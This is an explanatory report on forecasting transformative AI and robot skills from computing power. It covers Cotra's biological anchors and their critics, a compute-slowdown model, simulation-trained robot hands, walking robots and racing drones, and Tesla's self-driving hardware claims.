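H is in seconds. This product uses medians, while Cotra combined full distributions and got a result about ten times higher, near 10^30 × H.

H is the most uncertain number in the report. A language model gets feedback on its next word at once, so H can be about a second. A model that learns to run research projects might have to wait years to find out whether a project has worked. Cotra therefore used three ranges for H and added three other ways of tying the requirement to biology. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to the report from 2022, gives these medians:

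| Anchor | What the training run has to match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | a brain-sized model, H up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% or 20% |
| Genome | a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | a brain-sized model, H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
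| Long horizon | a brain-sized model, H from 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% or 15% |
| Evolution | all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Summaries of the draft differ on whether the short or the long horizon gets the 20% weight. The weights add up to 90%, and Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

For the lifetime anchor, a brain that does 10^15 FLOP per second for 32 years performs about 10^24 FLOP. AlphaStar had already used a tenth of that without being transformative, so Cotra raised the median to 10^28 FLOP and gave the anchor little weight. She was right to distrust the raw figure, since Grok 4 used 500 times as much compute and was not transformative either.

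Carey had used a similar milestone in 2018. He multiplied a median estimate for simulating a brain, 10^18 FLOP per second, by the 18 years of a childhood to get 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. He calculated that OpenAI's trend would pass this figure within three and a half years. The largest known training run came within about 12% of it in 2025. Carey's conditions included that the AI learns as efficiently as a person from similar data. Because of such conditions, reaching the compute figure doesn't test the forecast. If the AI falls short, nobody can tell whether the algorithm or the analogy was at fault.

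### From a requirement to a date

To get a date, Cotra projected what developers would be able to afford:

- Price: the cost of computing halves about every 2.5 years and levels off after falling a millionfold.
- Spending: the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025. The sum then doubles every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest country.
- Algorithmic progress: better methods halve the compute requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.

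The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the requirement distribution that lies below the compute a developer can afford that year. This gave about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She considered 2040 the earliest plausible median and 2080 the latest.

Cotra's projection of compute itself was very accurate. She estimated that AlphaStar took 10^23 FLOP and cost $1 million. For 2025, she assumed a thousand times that spending at a quarter of the price per FLOP, which implies a training run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26. OpenAI's trend line, which has no term for spending, missed the same run by a factor of 55,000. Cotra expected growth to slow to about 1.9-fold a year after 2025, but the evidence on that is still poor.

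### The 2022 revision and the input that was wrong

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040. In the original report she had imagined a model that could do nearly all the work of remote employees, especially scientific research. She now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because AI could then speed up its own development. She also came to think that such a model might not need to learn new skills efficiently, which made training on short tasks more plausible. Both changes lower the compute requirement.

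Astral Codex Ten finds the larger error in algorithmic progress. The retrospective draws on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who checked Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model against data from Epoch AI. Davidson's model adds the effect of AI on AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

| Growth per year | Forecast | Measured or since projected |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
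| Effective compute (compute × algorithms) | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap in effective compute. With the newer numbers, Davidson's model gives a median of 2030. Astral Codex Ten describes the distance from the AI of 2020 to the requirement as twelve orders of magnitude. Under the threshold formula, covering that distance takes 21.6 years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year and 11.7 years if it grows 10.7-fold.

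Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress came mainly from a single paper on image recognition. The paper measured how much compute a program needs to match AlexNet's results and found that the amount halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but could not yet do so for a transformative model. Later work found that the rate can differ tenfold between tasks and is higher on difficult tasks, which leave more room for improvement. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input.

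The higher rate is also uncertain. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate it at 3.5-fold a year from the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete, with a 95% interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold. Even the low end is well above Cotra's 1.3-fold.

Alexander's retrospective can show that an input was wrong when researchers have since measured it, but it can't yet show that the date was wrong, because transformative AI had not arrived when he wrote. He judged 2050 too late by comparing it with what other forecasters now expect. If they are wrong, 2030 could turn out to be less accurate than 2050.

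### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He thought forecasters could learn almost nothing about how much computation an AI program needs from the amount used by a brain or by evolution, because AI programs use computation so differently. He also expected new methods that a forecast based on steady algorithmic progress would miss. Astral Codex Ten compares this to the invention of the aeroplane, which nobody could build at any price in 1900 but people could build by 1920. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did, because if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

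Defenders of the report had conceded some of this. Earlier in 2021, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy wrote in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* that the method's complexity counted against its reliability and that it lacked the track record of climate modelling, but he still considered it the best available way to get an estimate. Epoch AI suggests reading the result as a soft upper bound, since training one huge model is an unusually crude way to build AI and researchers may find one that needs less compute.

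Another reply, from a commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines*, separates the framework from its biological anchors by pointing out that users can enter any requirement they like. Someone who thinks data is the scarce input can choose a very high requirement and have it fall as fast as data collection improves. This answers the charge that the framework is biased towards compute, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's main point, because the biology contributes nothing if the user supplies the requirement.

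In his 2026 retrospective, Alexander defends the report by arguing that its extreme anchors cancel out, so removing them hardly changes the estimate. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) answers with an imaginary economist who gives a 10% chance that the economy vanishes at the Second Coming and a 10% chance that aliens make everyone rich. These predictions also cancel out, but nobody would trust the rest of the economist's forecast. The essay applies this objection to the evolution anchor, which mostly counts the computation of nematodes, tiny worms with a few hundred neurons each.

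The essay is right that cancelling is not evidence of accuracy. It also notes that when an estimate multiplies five guesses, each off by a factor of two in a random direction, the product is typically off by a factor of almost five. At 3.6-fold growth a year, an error of that size moves the date by little more than a year. But H alone ranges over a factor of 10^9, which moves the date by 16 years.

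Yudkowsky expected a new method to arrive, and sources disagree about whether one has. Since about 2024, developers have had models reason at length before answering, which uses more computation when the model runs. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* treats this as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, since it altered the scaling behaviour Cotra relied on. A commenter there replied that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it adds little compared with the many orders of magnitude still to come from training. Astral Codex Ten agrees that progress sped up in 2024 but considers the change too small to count as a new paradigm.

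Yudkowsky's general expectation of earlier dates looks more accurate in 2026 than Cotra's median. His reason for it has less support so far, because most of the progress since 2020 has come from more compute and steadily better versions of known methods. The blogger Nostalgebraist's criticism that the elaborate model depended on one or two weakly supported numbers has held up better. He mainly meant the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper, but he also named algorithmic progress.

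### What a slowdown does to a forecast

Both forecasts depend on continued growth in compute. Whitfill and colleagues calculate what happens if that growth slows. They measure capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

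Their model has two parts. Capability Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic quality A. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also take compute. If compute for training and for experiments grows at the same rate, then

growth of Y = k × (1 + r) × growth of compute

where k is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute, and r is the percentage gain in algorithmic quality from 1% more compute for experiments. Growth here means the logarithm of the yearly factor. A slowdown therefore does damage twice, through smaller training runs and through slower algorithmic progress. If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the time horizon.

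To test whether k is constant, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in one family share the same algorithms, so compute is the main difference between them. A single value of k, about 0.45, fitted both families fairly well over four orders of magnitude. At that value, ten times the compute corresponds to a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

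The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, an AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 if the trend continued unbroken. At a success rate of 80%, the same milestone comes seven years later than on the unbroken trend. If the levelling-off among the largest models is real, the delays get longer, and the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

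A slowdown delays distant milestones most because more of the waiting time falls in the slow period. If the growth rate halves three years from now, a milestone two years away is not delayed, one five years away is delayed by two years, and one ten years away by seven. The towel-folding robot from the first section needed 6.3 years of threefold growth. With the same slowdown, it would take 9.6 years.

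The model rules out AI systems improving algorithms quickly without more compute. It also assumes that both past trends were steady, and the acceleration of 2024 casts doubt on that. If the time horizon started growing faster while compute did not, something other than the amount of compute was contributing, and a slowdown in compute might slow the time horizon's growth less than the model predicts.

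### The missing numbers

Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than it used for GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. GPT-5 was more capable, so a company's best model is not always the one trained with the most compute. A forecaster who judged capability by training compute would have ranked these two models in the wrong order.

Nobody has published estimates of training compute for the leading closed models of 2026. If compute had kept growing 5-fold a year from Grok 4, the largest run of September 2026 would have taken about 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The largest known data centre could do that in five and a half months, so such a run was physically possible. The known record had not moved for 14 months, which may mean that growth has slowed, that developers put their compute into something other than one big run, or that they keep their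 figures to themselves. The growth factor of 5 describes only the runs that outsiders can estimate, and applying it to 2027 means extrapolating from a last solid data point in July 2025.

### What applies to robots

Robot models built on language or vision models inherit the compute used to train those models, so a slowdown at the frontier would affect them too. Robot-specific training runs are much smaller, and their developers are far from any limit on spending. Growth from a small base can be very fast for a few years, as it was between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, but OpenAI's 2018 trend shows that extrapolating such a rate can be badly misleading.

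Robot forecasters also need a figure for algorithmic progress, the input that made Cotra's date wrong. The measured rates come from image recognition and language models. Cotra suspected that a transformative model would need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. If that is right, a threefold yearly gain in language models is little help in estimating the compute needed to train a robot to use its hands.

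Cotra assumed that collecting data would cost little compared with computation, which is reasonable for text from the internet but not for data from robots. Her median model needs 10^13 examples. If each were one second of a real robot at work, a hundred thousand robots running day and night would need more than three years to collect them. A model that only has to control a robot would need far fewer, but somebody would still have to record them. AlphaGo Zero generated its own training data by playing against itself. A robot can generate its own only where a simulator is accurate enough.

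Cotra's transformative model can also run in a data centre and respond slowly. It would need 10^16 FLOP per second, about five times the rated speed of Nvidia's 2025 robot computer, even counting that machine's 4-bit operations as full FLOP. Long reasoning before each answer has been the main new source of capability since 2024, but it is hard to use in a robot that has to choose its next movement within a tenth of a second.

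## Robot skills trained in simulation: a dexterous hand, walking and drone racing

More computing power allows more simulated practice, and nobody has to steer a robot to record it. If training compute predicts robot skill at all, it should do so for skills trained in simulation.

Systems built between 2018 and 2023 don't fit that expectation well. OpenAI used almost 10^21 FLOP to train a robot hand that failed in eight of ten attempts to solve a fully scrambled Rubik's cube. Research groups in Zurich trained a four-legged robot that climbs stairs and a racing drone that beat human champions, each with less than a thousandth as much compute.

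All of these robots learned by reinforcement learning. The policy tries movements, a program scores the results, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring movements become more likely.

### OpenAI's block-turning hand

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a policy for the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand with tendons. The hand had to turn a block on its palm until it matched a target orientation, then start on a new target. A trial ended after 50 successes, when the block fell, or when 80 seconds passed without a success. The policy earned points for each degree it turned the block closer to the target and 5 more for reaching it, and lost 20 for dropping the block.

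The policy practised only in simulation, because reinforcement learning needs millions of attempts and real robot hands are slow and break. The simulator ran on 6,144 processor cores, and eight graphics processors (GPUs) trained the policy on the results. Together they completed about two years of simulated practice per hour.

The simulator was a rough copy of the hand. It turned the joints directly instead of pulling on tendons, and it treated all surfaces as rigid. Without any variation in the simulator, a policy learned to turn the block after about three years of simulated practice, but a policy trained this way managed a median of zero turns on the real hand.

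### Domain randomization

OpenAI's answer to this sim-to-real gap was domain randomization: training in a great many slightly different simulations, so that the real world is just one more variation. It works as follows:

1. Measure the real hand and adjust the simulator to match it.
2. Choose a range for each uncertain quantity. Andrychowicz and colleagues let friction vary by 30% in either direction, masses by 50% and the size of the block by 5%.
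3. Draw new values at the start of each attempt and keep them until the attempt ends.
4. Add the faults of real equipment, such as noisy position readings, delayed movements, slack in the motors and tracking markers that briefly disappear.
5. Give the policy a memory, so that it can infer from the first few seconds which variation it is in and adjust its movements.

Memory helped the policy, as the researchers had hoped. After the policy had handled a block for five seconds, its internal state indicated in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average. On the real hand, the policy with memory achieved a median of 13 turns, compared with 3.5 for policies without it.

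Randomization raised the simulated practice needed for training from 3 years to about 100, and the computing time from 1.5 hours to 50. This 33-fold increase in compute went with an improvement from zero turns to 13, which is good evidence that compute can help close the gap between simulation and the real hand. But most of the gap remained. The same policy reached a median of 50 turns in simulation, the maximum, while its ten trials on the real hand ranged from 50 turns down to 1. With an eight-sided prism instead of a block, the median was 30 in simulation and 5 on the hand. The researchers also tried a ball and never got more than a few turns in a row. They suspected this was because they had not varied the way objects roll, or because a ball is more sensitive to small flaws that the simulator lacked, such as the screw holes in the hand.

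### Automatic randomization and the Rubik's cube

Choosing the ranges by hand took OpenAI months of trial and error. A year later, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, replaced it with automatic domain randomization, which widens the ranges as the policy improves:

1. Start with a single simulation that matches the measured hand, so that the lower and upper limits of every quantity are the same.
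2. Pick one quantity at random, say gravity, and set it to its current lower or upper limit. Draw everything else from within its current range.
3. Run the policy there and record how many successes it gets.
4. After enough such runs, take the average. If it is above a set threshold, move that limit outwards by one step. If it is below a second, lower threshold, move the limit back in.
5. Meanwhile, keep training the policy on simulations drawn from within all the current ranges, and repeat.

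By the end of training, gravity in the simulator ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (on Earth it is 9.8), and the heaviest cube weighed more than four times as much as the lightest.

The researchers tested the automatic method on the old block task with two policies that had the same network, training time and hardware. The policy trained with hand-chosen ranges averaged 42.5 turns in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand, while the one trained with automatic ranges averaged 40.5 and 13.3. Anyone forecasting from training compute, or even from simulator scores, would have expected the two to perform about equally on the real hand.

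They also reran the 2018 policy unchanged on the hand. Its average fell from 18.8 turns to 4.0, presumably because they had since rebuilt parts of the equipment.

The Rubik's cube was a harder test. A conventional program worked out the solution, and the policy only had to execute it. Each step was either turning the top face or flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top. For convenience, the researchers started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which takes the same movements. A full scramble required 43 consecutive steps without a drop or a long stall, and they gave each policy ten tries.

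| Ranges and training | How the system sensed the faces | Average steps completed | Half scramble (22 steps) | Full scramble (43 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen, about two weeks | sensors inside the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, about two weeks | sensors inside the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, months | sensors inside the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic, months, widest ranges | sensors inside the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
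| The same policy as in the row above | cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The best-known success rates, 60% for an easier scramble and 20% for a full one, depended on a cube with built-in electronics. With cameras only, the hand never completed the full sequence. Each policy was tried ten times, so 20% means two successes, and the true rate could easily be 10% or 40%.

The hand's individual movements were more reliable than these percentages suggest. If every step had the same chance of success, a 20% chance of completing 43 steps would mean that each step worked about 96% of the time. To complete the sequence nine times out of ten, each step would have to work about 99.8% of the time, a failure rate 15 times lower. With the exponent of 0.2 from the towel-folding example, that reduction would take about 760,000 times as much compute. That exponent was invented, and nobody has measured one for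 this hand, but the calculation shows how demanding long tasks are.

### How much compute the hand took

Akkaya and colleagues trained the cube policy for several months on 64 GPUs and 29,440 processor cores, giving it about 13,000 years of simulated practice. Epoch AI estimates that training took 8.6 × 10^20 FLOP for the cube policy and 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP for the block policy.

The cube figure can be checked with the formula of 6 FLOP per parameter per training example:

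1. 13,000 years are 4.1 × 10^11 seconds. At 12.5 movements a second, that makes 5.1 × 10^12 examples.
2. The layer sizes in the paper imply about 28 million parameters, counting both the policy and a second network that helps to train it.
3. 6 × 2.8 × 10^7 × 5.1 × 10^12 = 8.6 × 10^20 FLOP

This agrees with Epoch AI's estimate. The same calculation for the block, with 100 years of practice and about 6.5 million parameters, gives 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 150 times less than Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI probably used a different method there, perhaps one based on hardware and running time. The choice of method affects any fitted trend, because compute grew 4-fold between the two projects by Epoch AI's figures but almost 600-fold if both are calculated the same way.

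Both of Epoch AI's figures also exclude the simulator's computation, as all of Epoch AI's totals do. If each of the 29,440 cores performed 10^10 FLOP per second for three months, the simulator used 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP, more than the training did. For skills learned in simulation, the usual measure of training compute can therefore exclude most of the computation involved.

Turning a cube in a robot hand was still a research problem in 2026. *EigenDEXplore* (October 2026) used automatic domain randomization to train a different robot hand to turn a large cube. Its best method averaged 12.3 successes in a row in simulation. Each version trained for 2 billion simulated steps, about a twentieth of the steps in 100 years of practice with OpenAI's block. With the same amount of practice, the method outperformed the standard approach by using human hand postures to guide which movements the policy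 tries.

### Walking in twenty minutes

Training a robot to walk took far less compute than training the dexterous hand. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog, to cross slopes, stairs, rough ground and scattered obstacles. Training took less than 20 minutes on one workstation GPU, an Nvidia RTX A6000, and less than four minutes for flat ground.

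Earlier projects had spent 12 hours training a robot that walked without seeing the ground, and 82 to 120 hours training robots that could see it. Training became faster mainly because the simulator ran on the same GPU as the training. Simulators had previously run on ordinary processors, and moving data between them and the GPU could take far longer than the GPU's own work. Rudin and colleagues simulated 4,096 robots at once, each for only 24 time steps before the algorithm updated the policy.

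They also matched the terrain to each robot's performance, like levels in a video game. A robot that crossed its patch of ground started the next attempt on a harder one, and a robot that covered less than half the expected distance moved to an easier one. Stair height ranged from 5 centimetres on the easiest patches to 20 centimetres on the hardest.

The training run consisted of 1,500 updates of 98,304 steps each, or 147 million steps. At 50 steps per simulated second, this is 34 days of practice, or 12 minutes for each of the 4,096 robots.

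The policy climbed stairs of up to 20 centimetres almost every time in simulation. It also worked on the real ANYmal, but Rudin and colleagues give no success rate for those trials. The real robot was less robust than the simulated one because its laser scanner produced an imperfect map of the ground. Most problems occurred at high speed, so the researchers limited the robot to 0.6 metres per second.

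ANYmal's policy also does less than the word "autonomous" suggests. It moves the legs to follow a commanded direction and speed, but a person or another program has to decide where the robot should go. Similarly, a video of a robot running or dancing well doesn't show whether a person is steering it.

### A drone that beat champions

Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich and Intel, flew autonomously. In drone racing, human pilots wear headsets that show the view from an onboard camera and fly small four-rotor aircraft through a series of gates at more than 100 kilometres an hour. At the 2019 AlphaPilot competition for autonomous drones, the two best teams took almost twice as long as a professional pilot. *AlphaPilot*, a paper on that competition, described autonomous drones as "still far from human performance in terms of speed, versatility, and robustness".

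*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes racing Swift against three champions on a 75-metre track with seven gates. Each race was three laps long, and the pilots had a week to practise.

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover, 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta, two-time MultiGP International Open World Cup champion | 7 | 4 |
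| Marvin Schaepper, three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |

Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human. It lost four races after hitting the opponent, four after hitting a gate and only two because it was slower.

Swift and the human pilots each had advantages. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it had a sensor that measured the drone's acceleration, which a pilot on the ground cannot feel. The pilots had faster cameras, which took 120 images a second to Swift's 30.

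Swift's policy is tiny, with two layers of 128 artificial neurons and roughly 20,000 parameters. It was trained for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on a workstation with one Nvidia RTX 3090. The researchers then corrected the simulator with data from real flights and trained the policy for another 20 million steps. A separate network found the gates in the camera images, and conventional software estimated the drone's position.

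### What a compute threshold would have predicted

For each skill, the GPU's maximum speed multiplied by the running time gives an upper limit on the compute. The two GPUs are each rated at a little under 4 × 10^13 FLOP per second.

| Skill | GPU time | Upper limit, including any simulation on the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Walking over rough ground | 20 minutes | 5 × 10^16 FLOP |
| Drone racing | about 60 minutes, if the extra 20 million steps ran at the same speed | 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP |

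Training Swift's policy took far less compute. The formula used for OpenAI's hand gives about 3 × 10^13 FLOP if training uses each step once. Neither figure includes the many earlier runs researchers did to test their methods, and Swift's also excludes training the gate-finding network.

A forecast based on the human brain would have greatly overestimated Swift's training compute. Cotra's unadjusted figure for a human brain's first 32 years, 10^24 FLOP, is more than seven million times the upper limit for Swift. Counting only the pilots' week on the track gives 6 × 10^20 FLOP, which is still over 4,000 times that limit.

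To turn this into a date, a forecaster has to assume a budget. At the 2023 price of 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, 10^24 FLOP cost $2.5 million, while Swift's training cost about 30 cents. If a university group can spend $1,000 on a training run and the price halves every two and a half years, the group could afford 10^24 FLOP in about 2051, 28 years after Swift beat the champions. Assuming the budget of the largest AI developers would have given a date of 2021, when language models passed 10^24 FLOP in Epoch AI's data, but nobody was going to spend that much on a racing drone. With Cotra's adjusted figure of 10^28 FLOP, even the largest developers' budgets would have given a date after Swift's win.

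On-board compute gives a similar result. Swift found the gates with a small Nvidia Jetson TX2 computer rated at about 1.3 × 10^12 low-precision operations per second, about 1/75 of Moravec's estimate for the brain.

For walking, an animal is a fairer standard than a person, but using one produces the opposite error. Moravec's estimate for a mouse brain comes to about 3 × 10^18 operations in a year. The two GPUs that trained AlexNet in 2012 could have performed that many in about six weeks, so a threshold based on mice would have put robot walking almost a decade too early.

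A forecaster who knew the correct compute requirement would still have predicted the wrong date. Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, more than training Swift or the walking robot, so there was enough compute for champion-level drone racing in 2012, 11 years before a robot achieved it. In between, researchers developed better training algorithms (all the robots in this section used one from 2017), faster simulators and ways to correct simulators with real data. Compute probably helped these researchers indirectly, since they could run many more experiments when training took minutes instead of months.

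### Why the hand was harder

Most of the difference between the hand and the drone is due to contact. A drone in flight touches only air, and a short set of equations describes its motion well. Kaufmann and colleagues modelled the battery, the motors and the controller that drives them, and their simulator predicted the individual motor commands with less than 1% error.

They then measured the simulator's remaining errors. They flew the drone around the track three times, about 50 seconds in total, while an external camera system recorded its true position. They added the differences between the recordings and the simulator's predictions to the simulator and continued training there. In computer tests with realistic air resistance and sensor errors, Swift finished, but a policy without this correction could not complete a lap. Neither could one trained with ordinary domain randomization,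 which requires only compute and no real flight data.

A walking robot touches the ground mostly with its feet, so Rudin and colleagues had the simulator check for contact only at the feet, shanks, knees and body. Contact still took up a large part of the simulator's time. ANYmal's motors contain springs that are hard to describe with equations, so they used a small neural network to predict the motors' behaviour. Apart from that, varying the friction, adding sensor noise and occasionally pushing the simulated robots were enough for the skill to transfer to the real robot.

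A Rubik's cube has 26 outer pieces that press and rub against one another while several fingers push on them. OpenAI's model of the cube could move in 66 independent ways. Akkaya and colleagues made only a crude attempt to match it to a real cube and relied on randomization for the rest. They were using compute to make up for physics they could not model. This takes a lot of compute, because the policy has to cope with thousands of simulated variations of the cube in order to handle the real one. The problem persisted after the project. In October 2026, *Physical AI* singled out sim-to-real transfer for attention and had a separate section on simulated contact.

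All these tasks are easy to score, so scoring does not explain the difference. A simulator can measure exactly how far the block is from its target, how fast the robot is walking and how close the drone is to the next gate. Scoring programs are much harder to write for other jobs, such as checking whether a kitchen is clean, and without a reliable score, more simulated practice is of little use.

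The required reliability differed too. Swift lost eight of its 25 races through collisions, which would be far too many for a delivery drone. But a racer only has to beat opponents who also take risks, so winning 60% of the time counted as reaching champion level. The hand had to complete 43 steps without dropping the cube. Neither system was close to the 99% reliability standard common in industry.

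The successes also covered a narrow range of conditions. Swift had a map of the one track it raced on, and its simulator used aerodynamic data from flights there. Its vision could fail if the lighting changed, it was not trained to recover from a crash, and it did not account for its opponent. The human champions could continue after a crash if the drone still flew, and they could slow down when they had a safe lead.

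Walking is the most general of these skills, because a program can easily generate any number of stairs and slopes. Rudin and colleagues made small adjustments and trained several other robots in simulation, including a two-legged one. A generator for walking needs little more than the shape of the ground and how slippery it is, while one for housework would also have to produce cupboards, cables, wet sponges and half-open packets, each with its own physics.

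## Self-driving cars: forecasts that computing power would suffice

Driving has the longest public record of dated forecasts that tie a robot skill to computing power. Most of them come from Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk. Since 2016 Tesla has sold cars with the claim that they already have the hardware to drive themselves and need only software. Its main rival is Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project and runs its own fleet of taxis.

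### The hardware claim of 2016

On 19 October 2016 Tesla announced that every car leaving its factory had the hardware to drive itself much more safely than a person could. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet* (2016) reprints the announcement, which lists eight cameras, twelve ultrasonic sensors, a radar and a computer more than 40 times as powerful as the previous one. Musk told reporters that the hardware was fully capable of "Level 5 autonomy", according to The Drive. On the industry's scale, a Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere a person could. A Level 4 car also needs no driver, but only within certain areas or conditions, and a Level 2 car steers and brakes while a person watches the road.

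The claim is a threshold forecast about on-board compute that doesn't state the threshold. The factor of 40 compares the new computer with Tesla's old one, not with the amount of computation driving takes. Moravec at least derived his requirement from the retina. In 2016 nobody could measure how much computation unsupervised driving needed, because no program could drive anywhere without supervision on a computer of any size.

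Tesla expected to supply the software soon. Burgess (2016), in *All Tesla cars in production to now have full self-driving hardware*, gave 2017 as the year it would arrive. At first the new cars could do less than the old ones, because Tesla held back automatic emergency braking and lane holding while it calibrated the system. Ten years later, Tesla owners still had to supervise their cars' driving.

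### The 2019 computer and a million robotaxis

In April 2019 Tesla presented a replacement for the computer, now known as Hardware 3. VentureBeat (2019) reported that it performs 144 trillion operations per second. That is above Moravec's estimate for the human brain, but these operations are low-precision, as they were for Nvidia's robot computer.

At the same event, Musk repeated the 2016 claim for the new hardware. He said all Teslas then in production could drive without human intervention after a software update, and Fortune (2019) reported that he expected more than a million such cars by mid-2020. Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day* quotes him as promising "over a million robo taxis on the road" by the next year "for sure". He expected the cars to satisfy Tesla by the second quarter of 2020 and regulators to approve them in at least one place later that year.

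Some experts objected at the time. The Christian Science Monitor's *Musk plans to roll out fully self-driving Tesla next year* quotes Raj Rajkumar, who works on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon, predicting that people would die "because in the real world, crazy things happen". Investors also doubted the plan, and Tesla's shares fell 3.9%.

Tesla had no robotaxis in 2020. Waymo did open a driverless taxi service to the public that October, in suburbs of Phoenix.

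### Was training compute the constraint?

By 2023 Musk was talking about a different shortage, of Nvidia chips for training Tesla's driving models. He planned to spend well over $1 billion on Dojo, a supercomputer for training the models, because he could not buy enough of those chips, Hetzner (2023) reported in Fortune. In April 2024 he said that Tesla had been "training constrained" but no longer was, now that it had 35,000 Nvidia H100 chips at work, according to Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2024 Earnings Conference Call* (2024). He expected about 85,000 by the end of the year, according to DatacenterDynamics.

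At a third of their rated speed, 35,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a month. That is about 6% of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4, and a very large amount for a robot model. But Musk gave only the number of chips, and Tesla may have divided them among many smaller training runs.

Tesla's first robotaxis began operating in Austin, Texas, 14 months after that call, with a safety monitor in each car. It apparently took another 14 months to remove all the monitors from the Austin fleet. More training compute may well have helped, since the first driverless Teslas came after it. But if compute had been the last obstacle, the delay should have been much shorter.

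### The older computers

Steiner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus* that Musk called the coming year "pivotal" on an earnings call in January 2025. On the same call, Musk conceded that Tesla would have to replace the Hardware 3 computers in the cars of customers who had paid for Full Self-Driving, Tesla's name for its driving software. In 2019, he had said that these computers would need only a software update.

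Axios' *Teslas are aging like old smartphones you can't upgrade* (2026) puts the number of affected cars at about 3.5 million, or 40% of all Teslas on the road. Many owners had paid thousands of dollars in advance, and some have sued. Tesla offered them a discount on a new car or a replacement of the computer, cameras and wiring. Because the cameras must be replaced too, the older cars may lack more than computing power. In October 2026 Tesla still had no clear plan for the upgrades, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026), which relays a report by the trade site Electrek.

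Tesla claimed that each of two generations of its computer would be powerful enough for self-driving, and withdrew the claim about the second after almost six years. Moravec, who unlike Tesla had not sold the computer to anyone, also raised his estimate of the computing power needed each time ordinary computers passed it.

### Why a car cannot run just any model

A car on a motorway travels three metres in a tenth of a second, so its model must always finish computing on time. Chiam, Fong and Shan (2026), in *Where Does a Robot Think*, an analysis for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, explain that robot developers therefore start with the hardware the machine can carry and build a model that fits, whereas language-model developers train the best model they can and then find hardware to run it.

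The largest model that fits follows from a short calculation. Running a neural network takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, which is one of the small pieces into which the model divides its input. The limit on the number of parameters N is therefore

N = (operations per second × seconds available) / (2 × tokens)

If a computer with Hardware 3's rating reaches a third of that speed, it performs 4.8 × 10^13 operations per second. Chiam and colleagues put one camera frame at tens to a few hundred tokens, so eight cameras might produce 2,000. If the car needs ten decisions a second, each decision can use 4.8 × 10^12 operations, and N is 1.2 billion parameters. A company with a hundred times as many training chips can train a far larger model, but the car's computer will still be limited to 1.2 billion parameters.

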